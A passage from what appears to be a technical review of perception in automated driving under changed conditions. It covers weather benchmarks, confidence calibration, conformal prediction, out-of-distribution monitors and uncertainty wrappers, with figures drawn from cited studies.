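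Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling to differ little between old and new conditions in practice. In their example of a spam filter moving to a new user, this means that people broadly agree about what spam is. The assumption also seems reasonable for snow, since a person in snow is still a person. It fails for the person carrying a mirror, because the mirror reflects a patch of sky and parked cars. In the training images such a patch meant that nobody was there, but here it hides the person's torso.

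Later theory has mostly kept a term of this kind. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes the bounds of this family as having a part that cannot be estimated without labels from the new conditions. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ, which is usually intractable to compute, with the distance between the correct labellings in the old and new conditions. This distance is easier to interpret but needs the same missing labels. Of the 24 bounds or groups of bounds that Redko and colleagues compare, 16 have a term that cannot be estimated. They also list five impossibility results, all for settings without labels from the new conditions.

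### Fog, rain, snow and darkness

Measuring the error rate in a new condition requires labelled recordings of that condition. ACDC, an older dataset, provides them for street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors of different designs on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adjustment.

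Each detector's score is its average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its boxes are right, over all confidence cut-offs. A box counted as right if it had the correct label and overlapped the labelled object closely enough. The overall score is the mean over four classes: cars, buses, trucks and people. The table shows the results for YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-day score. Losses are relative to that score.

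| Condition | People labelled | People missed | Loss of score, people | Loss of score, all four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (BDD100K) | 4,242 | 45% | – | – |
| Fog | 238 | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Snow | 778 | 53% | 10% | 24% |
| Night | 829 | 64% | 35% | 54% |

(Herd and colleagues' detector missed 35% of the people in an equally large clear-day set, so the level of these figures depends a lot on the detector and its settings.)

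All five detectors scored between 9% and 13% lower on people in fog. The last column shows no harm from fog only because it averages across object types. The score for buses rose from 62% to 69%, but the fog images contain just 23 buses.

Darkness was the worst condition for every detector. Overall losses were 50% to 63%, with losses of 22% to 34% for cars, 35% to 49% for people, and 73% to 91% for buses and trucks. The figures for trucks are imprecise because only 22 trucks appear in the night images. YOLO11m found 5 of them, so the 95% range for the share it finds at night is about 8% to 45%, if the 22 are independent. It found 59% on a clear day, which is above that range, so it probably does perform worse on trucks at night.

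Relative losses can also make a weak detector look good. Faster R-CNN, an older design, kept 80% of its clear-day score on average across the four conditions, more than any other detector. YOLO11m kept 75%, but its clear-day score was higher, and it had the better overall score in all four conditions.

The two datasets differ in location and camera as well as weather. Mahin and colleagues have no clear-day score on ACDC, so some of each loss may be due to the change of dataset. They also trained each detector only once. Still, the losses at night are large and appear in all five designs, so it is hard to attribute them all to a different camera or an unlucky training run.

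### Dirty lenses and missing lidar points

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, studied loss of signal by damaging the inputs of an existing model, BEVFusion, without retraining it. BEVFusion combines six cameras and a lidar into a single view from above and draws three-dimensional boxes around objects. Kumar and colleagues blurred parts of the camera images, using the shapes of real dirt on lenses, and removed lidar points at random. Scores are mean average precision on nuScenes.

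| Sensors used | Damage | Score before | Score after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | Moderate blur | 35.6% | 20.9% | 41% |
| Lidar only | Heavy point loss | 64.7% | 34.1% | 47% |
| Both | Camera blur | 68.5% | 65.7% | 4% |
| Both | Lidar point loss | 68.5% | 50.1% | 27% |

The combined model's performance fell much less than that of either sensor alone. With damaged lidar it scored 50.1%, more than clean cameras (35.6%) or damaged lidar (34.1%) alone, so it must have been using both. However, it depends mainly on lidar, so a manufacturer who counts the camera as a full backup would be overestimating the camera.

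Performance may be worse in real fog than in these tests. Kumar and colleagues removed points at random, regardless of distance, whereas fog weakens distant returns more and adds false points close to the car. They also degraded the data from only one sensor at a time, but fog affects both sensors together. They had to simulate the damage because nuScenes contains too few cases of severe fog, rain or dirt for a controlled study. Conditions that are rare in the recordings are also hard to train for, because there are so few examples.

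### Does ordinary test performance predict performance under shift?

If a detector's clear-day score predicted its score in other conditions, designers could skip much of the testing in those conditions. Two groups of researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether it does.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that many models can get the same score on held-out data, the ordinary test, and still behave differently in use. Suppose one pedestrian detector relies on people's legs and another on the shadows at their feet. They do equally well on sunny test images, but the detector that relies on shadows fails under cloud. Engineers do not choose between these solutions, and may not know which one they have. Google Research's summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges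 for Machine Learning*, notes that behaviour in deployment can vary even between training runs. The 2022 journal version gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. It treats underspecification as a separate problem from a mismatch between training and deployment data, so collecting data that match the ODD would not necessarily solve it.

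Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found much more regularity. They trained over 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on shifted data. They plotted each accuracy as the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On this scale the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line's *R*², the share of variation it explains, was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a reconstruction of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 0.990 for 790 models tested on images with artificial fog, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

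Models can lose accuracy under a shift even when their scores fall on a line. For instance, if a shift lowered every converted score by 0.6, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy would drop to 75%, one with 95% to 85%, and one with 99% to 96%. But the order of the models would stay the same, and improving ordinary accuracy would reliably improve accuracy under that shift. Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it.

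Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On tissue images from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% ordinary accuracy had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. The pattern also did not hold for some artificial corruptions, notably Gaussian noise. For photographs from wildlife cameras at new sites, models first trained on a large general image set followed a different line from the other models, with an *R*² of 0.881 compared with 0.536.

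Part of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, and over such a range the good ones tend to do better everywhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same ordinary score, which differ only by the scatter around the line. That scatter can be small on a plot running from poor models to excellent ones and still matter to a manufacturer choosing between two good ones. In the tissue images, it was enormous.

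It is unclear which case driving resembles. None of the datasets for which Miller and colleagues report a close line comes from driving. One possible reason they give for the spread on tissue images is that images from the same slide or hospital are very similar. Driving recordings have a similar problem because thousands of frames come from a few cities, so a detector can probably score well by using features peculiar to those streets.

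Mahin and colleagues' more recent results give some support to both positions. Their five detectors ranked almost the same in the four adverse conditions as on a clear day, with only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8n, a small detector, changing places. The order could reverse more sharply within a single class. YOLOv8n detected trucks better than Faster R-CNN on clear days (56% against 48%) but worse in rain (39% against 47%). Five detectors are too few to establish a linear trend, but a team choosing between these two on clear-day truck scores alone would have picked the worse one for rain.

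Even if the line fit perfectly, researchers would need labelled data from the new condition to draw it, because they must first measure the accuracy of several models there. They can then predict another model's accuracy in that condition from its ordinary score. The line for fog may not apply to snow, so they can't rely on it for a condition with no labelled data. Estimating λ in the bound also requires labelled data from the new condition.

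### Testing for conditions nobody listed

All these experiments test conditions that their designers had thought of. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) assembled 75 visual corruptions for image classifiers and explicitly distinguished this from work on "unknown unknowns". Later driving benchmarks, including nuScenes-C, follow the same approach. KITTI-C has 27 types of corruption for cameras and lidar, each at five severity levels. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests its method on three of them: rain, fog and strong sunlight.

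In this literature, "unknown" usually means absent from the model's training data. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises training and testing on the same corruptions. It instead trains on clean nuScenes data and tests on "unknown" corruptions, such as fewer lidar beams or missing cameras. This is a fairer test because the model cannot have learned to handle those corruptions in training. But the researchers still had to think of each corruption to write the program that applies it.

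*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) conflates the two meanings by giving samples outside the ODD as examples of the unsafe and known, and samples outside the training data as examples of the unsafe and unknown. Snow was outside the training data of all five of Mahin and colleagues' detectors, but everyone involved knew about snow. For a manufacturer whose ODD excludes snow, their snow results are a direct but rough measurement of performance in an excluded condition, whereas they are only a proxy for performance in the mirror case.

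Datasets of unusual objects come closer to testing unpredicted conditions. Two older ones, CODA and SegmentMeIfYouCan, contain road scenes with objects that ordinary driving datasets do not label, and researchers use them to test whether a model detects these objects. A good result shows that a model can react to objects missing from its label list, as it would need to do with a rope or a fallen load. However, human annotators had to notice and mark each object, so these datasets are unlikely to include an object that people also overlook, or a reflection that they mistake for the street behind it.

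Benchmark makers may also favour conditions that people find difficult, including some that hardly affect a network. Ryan and McDermid suspected that fog might not be hard for a network. Mahin and colleagues' results partly support this, since four of the five detectors lost less than 1% of their score for cars in fog.

A poor result on listed conditions is much stronger evidence about unlisted ones than a good result is. If a detector misses many more people merely because it is dark, there is little reason to trust it in stranger circumstances. YOLO11m's losses for people in four conditions were 10%, 24%, 10% and 35%, but these are a weak basis for predicting its loss in a fifth. Researchers chose the four because they were well known and possible to film, not at random from everything a car can meet.

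## Does a learned component's confidence remain reliable when conditions change?

Measuring a pedestrian detector's error rate in snow requires labelled recordings of snow, but the detector gives a confidence score with every detection, even without labels. If the score fell whenever the detector became less accurate, the car could slow down or give more weight to another sensor, even in conditions that nobody had tested.

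The score comes from a raw number, the logit, which the network's last layer computes for each possible box. A fixed function maps the logit *z* to a value between 0 and 1. With a single class this is usually

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

so a logit of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90. Training raises the logits of boxes around people and lowers those of other boxes, but it doesn't ensure that 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.90 are right. A detector is calibrated if this does hold, at 0.90 and at every other level.

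### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A test team sorts the boxes into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin, *c*(*b*), with the share of its boxes that are right, *r*(*b*):

ECE = Σ [*n*(*b*) / *N*] × |*r*(*b*) − *c*(*b*)|.

Here *n*(*b*) is the number of boxes in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 boxes with an average confidence of 90%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. A second bin holds the other 40 with an average confidence of 30%, and 12 of them (30%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0% = 6%.

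Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a low ECE does not make a confidence score useful. If 70% of boxes are right and the detector gives every box a confidence of 0.7, the ECE is zero, but the score does not separate right boxes from wrong ones. The paper therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It is 0.21 for this detector and would be zero for one that gave every right box a confidence of 1 and every wrong box a confidence of 0.

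Both measures leave out the people a detector misses, because a person without a box has no confidence score. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m missed many more people at night than on a clear day, yet its ECE fell from 2.1% to 1.4% because the boxes it still output were slightly better calibrated. Other designs became less well calibrated. The ECE of DETR, the only transformer-based detector of the five, rose from 44% to 58% at night, and that of Faster R-CNN rose from 20% to 28% in rain.

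### Why a correction need not carry over

Engineers can correct a badly calibrated score after training. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by one number, *T*, chosen to make confidence match outcomes as closely as possible on labelled images kept out of training. If *T* is 2, the logit of 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.75. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a never-decreasing step function from the original confidence to the share of boxes that were right. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) studied networks that label every pixel and found that some flexible corrections make the labelling worse by changing which label has the highest probability. Temperature scaling cannot change which label that is.

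The same correction applies to every image, even when conditions differ from those in which the engineers fitted it. A detector calibrated on the smudges at dusk, 30% of which are people, still gives them a confidence of 0.3 in the town with few bollards, where 90% of them are people. Snow does change the image, so the score could change too, but if neither the training images nor the correction set contain snow, it would change by the right amount only by luck.

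Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods under such shifts. They trained classifiers on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on 16 types of distortion at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under weak distortion, but the ECE grew considerably as the distortion became stronger. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images that contained no digits. Most methods still produced high confidence in some digit.

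Ensembles, which combine several networks, were the most accurate under distortion and had the lowest ECE under strong distortion. The experiments used ten members, though five gave most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium and strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage does not seem to come from size alone.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

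Engineers build an ensemble by training several networks of the same design on the same data, each from a different random starting point. In use, every network processes the same image, and the software averages their probabilities for each class. If the training data do not determine the answer for an image, the networks may have learned different solutions, and their outputs then differ.

Dropout sampling produces a similar spread of outputs from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on and process an image ten times, they get ten slightly different outputs, which they can average like those of an ensemble. This takes less training time than an ensemble but still requires ten passes per image. *A Critical Synthesis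 of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) also tests a compromise in which ten small output networks share one large image encoder.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of class probabilities is. For probabilities *p*(*c*) it is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*),

which is 0 bits when one class has probability 1 and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. For *M* members with outputs *p*₁, …, *p*_M and average *q*, the total predictive entropy splits exactly:

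*H*(*q*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*ₘ) + (1/*M*) Σₘ Σ_c *p*ₘ(*c*) log₂ [*p*ₘ(*c*) / *q*(*c*)].

The members' average entropy is the aleatory part. The epistemic part is the remaining term, which measures how far the members' outputs lie from their average. (The formula can be proved by writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference, since one piece cancels the average entropy and the other is *H*(*q*).) The split has the same form as the one for variance in a detector's error rate, with networks in place of possible error rates.

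This example uses two members and two classes, person and bollard. The first two columns give each class's probability in per cent, and the others are in bits.

| Member A | Member B | Total | Aleatory | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0/100 | 0/100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the object in the last row is a person, both members are wrong and every measure is zero. The formula uses only the members' outputs, so it doesn't measure errors they share. For example, every member can give a probability of zero that the person with the mirror is there. Shared errors are to be expected with unfamiliar objects because all the members learned from the same images.

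The labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" can be misleading for the same reason. Two members that both output 50/50 for a dusk scene add a full bit to the aleatory part, even if training on more dusk images would have resolved the uncertainty.

How often ensemble members converge on the same answer seems to vary a lot. In a task unrelated to driving, *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error. For an ensemble of five, the correlation was 0.83 under a strong shift but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild shifts, apparently because the members had learned nearly the same function. Dropout sampling gave 0.45, 0.21 and 0.42 for the strong, moderate and mild shifts. An ensemble's estimated uncertainty can therefore track its error well when conditions change obviously, but hardly at all when the change is subtler.

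### Tests on driving data

Ensembles are harder to use for object detection than for image classification, because the members output different sets of boxes and software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) combined the outputs of six networks, and separately of six dropout passes, by grouping nearby boxes of the same class and discarding any box left alone in its group. A pedestrian detected by only one of the six networks would therefore disappear from the output, even though an ensemble should expose this kind of disagreement.

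On ordinary nuScenes recordings, the camera detector's average precision fell from 38% to 33% with the ensemble and 37% with dropout. Its calibration error rose slightly, from 8.6% to 9.1% with the ensemble and 9.5% with dropout. The researchers blame the grouping step, which merged small objects that were close together, such as traffic cones. The success of ensembles on photographs does not guarantee that they will work well in detectors.

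Corrections applied after training did better. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted them on 40% of the nuScenes validation set, then tested them on the rest and on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption at three strengths. The table gives the ECE for corrections fitted separately to each object class. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another.

| Correction | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
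|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Platt scaling | 4.0% | 8.0% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Isotonic regression reduced the camera detector's calibration error by about 5.6 percentage points on both ordinary and corrupted data. Corruption added about 4.5 points with or without the correction, so the corrected error more than doubled from 3%. A team that measured calibration only on ordinary data would have underestimated the error on corrupted data.

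The method in the last row also estimates how closely a detector's internal description of each object resembles those of correctly detected training objects, and adjusts the confidence accordingly, an idea borrowed from monitors that check the input instead of the output. On corrupted camera data, this adjustment lowered the error by only 0.2 points, whereas fitting isotonic regression to each class separately lowered it from 12.0% to 7.4%. The adjustment helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The error there was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with both.

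*LanePerf* (2025) compared ways to estimate a lane detector's performance in new conditions without labels from those conditions. Calibrating on data from the training conditions tended to make the estimates worse in other conditions. Changes of scene caused larger errors than changes of weather, so testing a confidence score only with artificial fog and rain could understate its errors.

Segmentation networks allow a fuller test of confidence because they give every pixel a label and a confidence, so a missed person still counts as a group of wrongly labelled pixels. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took networks trained with labels from clear-weather Cityscapes images and tested them on ACDC images of fog, rain, snow and darkness. With one common training method, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 22.8% without correction, 20.2% with temperature scaling fitted on clear images,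 and 17.7% with an ensemble. The ensemble also had a lower ECE than this temperature scaling with the three other training methods, which agrees with the 2019 results.

Li and colleagues' own method learns a separate temperature for each pixel from mixtures of clear and adverse images. It reached an ECE of 12.2%, about as good as the 12.6% of a network trained on labelled adverse images. But all the networks they corrected had already learned from unlabelled images of the adverse conditions, and one trained on clear images alone had an ECE of 32.7%. A manufacturer can collect unlabelled images of snow fairly cheaply, but it cannot collect images of a condition that nobody has thought of.

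Even in familiar conditions, ensembles and dropout do not reliably give the best calibration. Landgraf and colleagues got their best calibration on Cityscapes from the shared-encoder ensemble, but processing was slower and accuracy slightly lower. On another set of street scenes, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) found full ensembles best on most measures but not on calibration. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that switching off more units in dropout improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

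### Conformal prediction

None of these methods promises anything about how often the result will be right. Conformal prediction does, by replacing a single answer with a range or a set of answers. Suppose engineers want a margin around the left edge of a pedestrian's box that contains the true edge 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled people from outside the training set, measure the detector's error on each left edge, and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 12 pixels, they add a margin of 12 pixels on either side of each new left edge. In general, with *n* examples and an accepted failure rate α, they use the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and obtain

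*P*(true value lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof assumes only that the 99 people and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new person's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but the margin is then wide. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) divide the accepted failure rate by four to cover all four edges at once, and the guarantee holds however the four errors depend on one another.

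The guarantee holds only on average over all conditions. If 5% of the people appear at dusk, the margin could cover 50% of them and 92% of the rest and still cover about 90% overall. The guarantee also applies only to people for whom the detector has output a box. It can fail even in conditions that the calibration data includes, because frames from a handful of drives are not exchangeable with frames from a new drive.

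Conformal prediction assumes that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, and this assumption fails when conditions shift. If 30% of edge errors in snow exceed a 12-pixel margin, the margin covers only 70% of edges there, and the procedure doesn't reveal the shortfall. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations of the assumption are very common. Even a new mix of familiar groups can cause a shortfall. In tests outside driving, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method missed its coverage target for some mixes. Versions that adapted to the mix met the target, as did a version designed for the worst case, though its coverage was far higher than required.

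Engineers who know how the inputs have changed can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight of an input *x* as

*w*(*x*) = *P*_new(*x*) / *P*_old(*x*),

or how much more often it occurs in the new conditions than in the old. If dusk makes up 2% of the calibration set and 20% of winter driving, each dusk example counts 10 times and each noon example about 0.82 times. The margin then comes from the weighted errors, and the 90% guarantee holds again, provided that the weights are correct and that the right answer for a given input has not changed.

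The calculation fails for heavy snow because *P*_old is zero for images that never occurred in the old conditions, and no weight can make up for missing examples. In the town with few bollards, every weight is 1 because the images look the same, but the right answers have changed, so the guarantee no longer holds. Weighting therefore helps when the mix of covered conditions changes in a known way, but it does not help with the mirror.

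### Hard cases within covered conditions

Most of a car's driving takes place in conditions its designers planned for, and some of those, such as dusk, are difficult. A confidence score that separates hard cases from easy ones is useful in these conditions, even if it fails in unplanned ones such as snow, because the car can slow down when it detects a blurry shape with a confidence of 0.3.

A network can learn to estimate the difficulty of each image in a single pass. Engineers add an output for the variance σ² of each box edge and train the network to minimise

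(error)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

A large variance reduces the penalty when the error is large, but the logarithm makes the penalty higher when the error is small. The average penalty is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error for images of that kind. Earlier work that Ries and colleagues cite found that these variance estimates rise with occlusion, distance and poor image quality.

Ries and colleagues used them to give hard boxes wider conformal margins and easy boxes narrower ones. They allowed a 10% failure rate per edge, which guarantees that at least 60% of whole boxes are covered. On KITTI, fixed margins covered 75% of boxes and variable margins covered 72%. The variable margins fitted more tightly, raising the overlap between the widened box and the true one from 75% to 80%. They also reduced a combined penalty for width and misses by 18% on KITTI, 8% on BDD100K and 11% on CODA,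 a dataset of unusual road objects.

On CODA, the margins covered 70% to 72% of boxes, although the detector had learned from BDD100K and the objects were new to it. However, the researchers apparently set the margins using labelled CODA images drawn at random from the same collection as the test images. The calibration and test images were therefore exchangeable, so the result is not evidence that conformal prediction withstands a shift. Even with this calibration, the margins corrected a smaller share of badly placed boxes on CODA than on the other two datasets.

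## Can a vehicle detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for?

A pedestrian detector's confidence score comes from the same network that makes the errors, so the score can stay high when the network encounters something it never learned about. A vehicle can also carry a separate monitor that checks whether current conditions still resemble those the designers planned for. The monitor may examine a few listed attributes of the drive, a single image, or a batch of recent images.

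### Checks of listed attributes

The simplest monitor checks whether measurements are within the limits of the ODD. For the emergency braking system, it uses the car's speed and map position, and readings from a rain sensor and a light sensor. At 70 km/h, or at night, the car is outside the ODD and the system can switch itself off. Engineers can read and test such a rule like any other braking rule.

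Some attributes, such as rain, are harder to measure than position and speed. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) mentions that rain can be detected with a rain sensor or with a neural network trained to recognise it. Such a network is another learned component with its own error rate, and it can also make errors in unfamiliar weather.

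Attribute checks suit conditions that the designers excluded, such as heavy snow, because the designers have named something engineers can try to measure. A person carrying a mirror changes none of the measured attributes, so every check passes. Engineers could add a check for large reflective objects, but only if they had already thought of them.

The checks catch some unpredicted conditions by accident, such as the beach at low tide, but miss those that happen to fit the wording of the ODD.

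### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. It needs no list of conditions, so in principle it could react to the mirror. One common design is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The first compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from them. Because the pair was trained only on images from the training data, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The detector measures the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image and raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold.

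In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) added an autoencoder to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They wanted to keep the car from braking for objects that are not people. Five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented these objects. When the autoencoder flags an object, SMIRK discards the pedestrian detector's box and does not brake. The table shows the results on 208,884 verification images, 202,712 of which contained a pedestrian.

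| | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 198,457 | 195,695 |
| Wrong boxes | 990 | 533 |
| Pedestrians missed | 4,255 | 7,017 |

The autoencoder removed 457 wrong boxes and 2,762 correct ones, about six correct boxes for each wrong one. The share of pedestrians missed rose from 2.1% to 3.5%. In an earlier test it did far better, cutting wrong boxes from 711 to 20 while misses rose only from 191 to 212. Both tests used simulated people who did not appear in training, but the verification images added a child and a construction worker, who may have looked less like the people in the training images.

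The autoencoder still helped SMIRK meet its safety requirements, which allowed wrong boxes in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The detector alone produced them in 0.21% of images, and adding the autoencoder reduced this to 0.015%. Only 210 of the detector's original 4,255 misses were within 80 metres, so many of the misses the autoencoder added may also have been too far away to matter for braking.

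SMIRK's response to an alarm seems more worrying than its error rates. A system that ignores whatever looks unfamiliar will not brake for a traffic cone, but it may not brake for a person in a mascot costume either. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly after a single alarm, whatever later frames contain. (Borg and colleagues switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.)

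The test provides little evidence about unpredicted conditions, because its designers chose the five shapes and one of them, the cylinder, was in the development images. An autoencoder that averages its error over a whole street scene is also poor at detecting a small strange object in an ordinary street, because the object hardly changes the average.

Measuring unfamiliarity also seems to help more with some kinds of change than with others. The similarity adjustment that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested helped more in an unfamiliar city than under simulated corruption.

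### Comparing batches of images

A single image may look normal even though the recent ones, taken together, are too dark or too blurred. SafeML, a method that Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) explains, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. Engineers first choose some numerical feature, such as brightness, and compute *F*(*x*), the share of training images whose value is at most *x*. In use, the car does the same for the latest batch. One measure of the difference, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two:

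*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_training(*x*) − *F*_batch(*x*)|.

If 20% of the training images but 80% of the batch fall below some brightness level, the distance *D* is at least 0.6. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the car can ignore the network's output or change its own behaviour.

Choosing that threshold is difficult. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replaced the yes-or-no answer with a value between 0 and 1. They added artificial fog and frost to some of the test images for a network that recognises traffic signs. They then built batches with a rising share of images outside the intended conditions, measured each batch's distance from the training data, and fitted a curve relating that distance to the share of signs the network got wrong. In use, the curve gives an estimated error rate for each new distance. Distances below the smallest one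 seen during fitting give 0, and those above the largest give 1.

Farhad and colleagues took their features from the network's last layer, reducing its 100 outputs to 11 combinations. Raw pixels had separated normal and damaged images less clearly. They rejected a batch of 50 images if its estimated error rate was above 50%. The table gives the results for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A "bad" batch is one in which the network actually got more than half of the signs wrong.

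| Damage in the test | Batches rejected | Of these, wrongly | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in the fitting | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Motion blur and defocus | 13 | 5 | 0 |

The estimate still picked out the bad batches when both kinds of damage were new, but it also rejected more acceptable batches. The counts are rough. For fog and frost, the number of bad batches should be the same for every distance measure, but the reported figures imply between 8 and 12. In a comparison with the older fixed thresholds tuned for the same data, the new estimate missed 15 to 29 bad batches and the thresholds missed 100 to 104.

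A cut-off at 50% errors is also very lax for a braking system, and a subtler change may not reach it. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* reports values of 0.88 to 1.00 when a traffic-sign network received photographs of house numbers, compared with at most 0.11 for traffic signs. For a person detector trained on the everyday photographs in COCO, street scenes from Cityscapes gave only 0.43 to 0.47, compared with at most 0.15 for COCO images. A cut-off of 0.3 would have stopped every Cityscapes batch, but a cut-off of 0.5 would have let them all through. An engineer without examples of the new condition does not know which cut-off to choose.

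Filling a batch also takes time. A camera that supplies ten images a second needs five seconds to fill a batch of 50, and a car at 60 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. If the mirror is in view for one second, it appears in 10 of the 50 images, and the other 40 dilute its effect. The method therefore suits lasting changes, such as fog or an ageing sensor, better than a single strange object.

Farhad and colleagues compare features one at a time and average the results, so their distance can also miss a new combination of individually ordinary values. They take the features from the network being monitored, so the distance is also unlikely to reflect differences that the network has learned to filter out.

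Comparing images cannot help in the town with few bollards, because the smudges there look the same as before, but a map check might stop the car from operating there.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper combines several such checks into one number, an upper limit on the chance that the current output is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the idea, using traffic-sign recognition as the example. The wrapper treats the network as a black box and estimates its uncertainty from outside, so it can use information that the network never receives, such as the car's position or a rain sensor's reading.

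Kläs and Sembach divide the uncertainty into three parts. Model fit concerns the errors the network makes in general, which ordinary testing measures. Input quality concerns how much worse the network does when something like rain or a dirty lens spoils the image. Scope compliance concerns whether the car is using the network in the conditions the network was built for.

A decision tree handles input quality. Each branching point tests one factor, such as whether it is raining or whether the object is more than 15 metres away, and sends the image down one of two branches. Engineers build the tree from labelled images, choosing the tests that best separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones. Each end point, or leaf, represents a group of situations with a similar error rate, and a domain expert can read the path that leads to it.

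The engineers next send a fresh set of labelled images through the tree and count the errors in each leaf. These images must be representative of the intended conditions. The wrapper does not use the plain error rate but an upper limit on it at a chosen confidence level. If a leaf receives 200 independent images without an error, the limit at 99.9% confidence is

1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 3.4%.

This is the zero-error bound from ordinary testing, applied to one leaf at a stricter level. The sharp borders between leaves can produce odd results. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, the uncertainty estimate for a pedestrian at 14.9 metres differs markedly from the estimate for one at 15.1 metres. Combining many trees smoothed such jumps but made the wrapper slower and harder to interpret.

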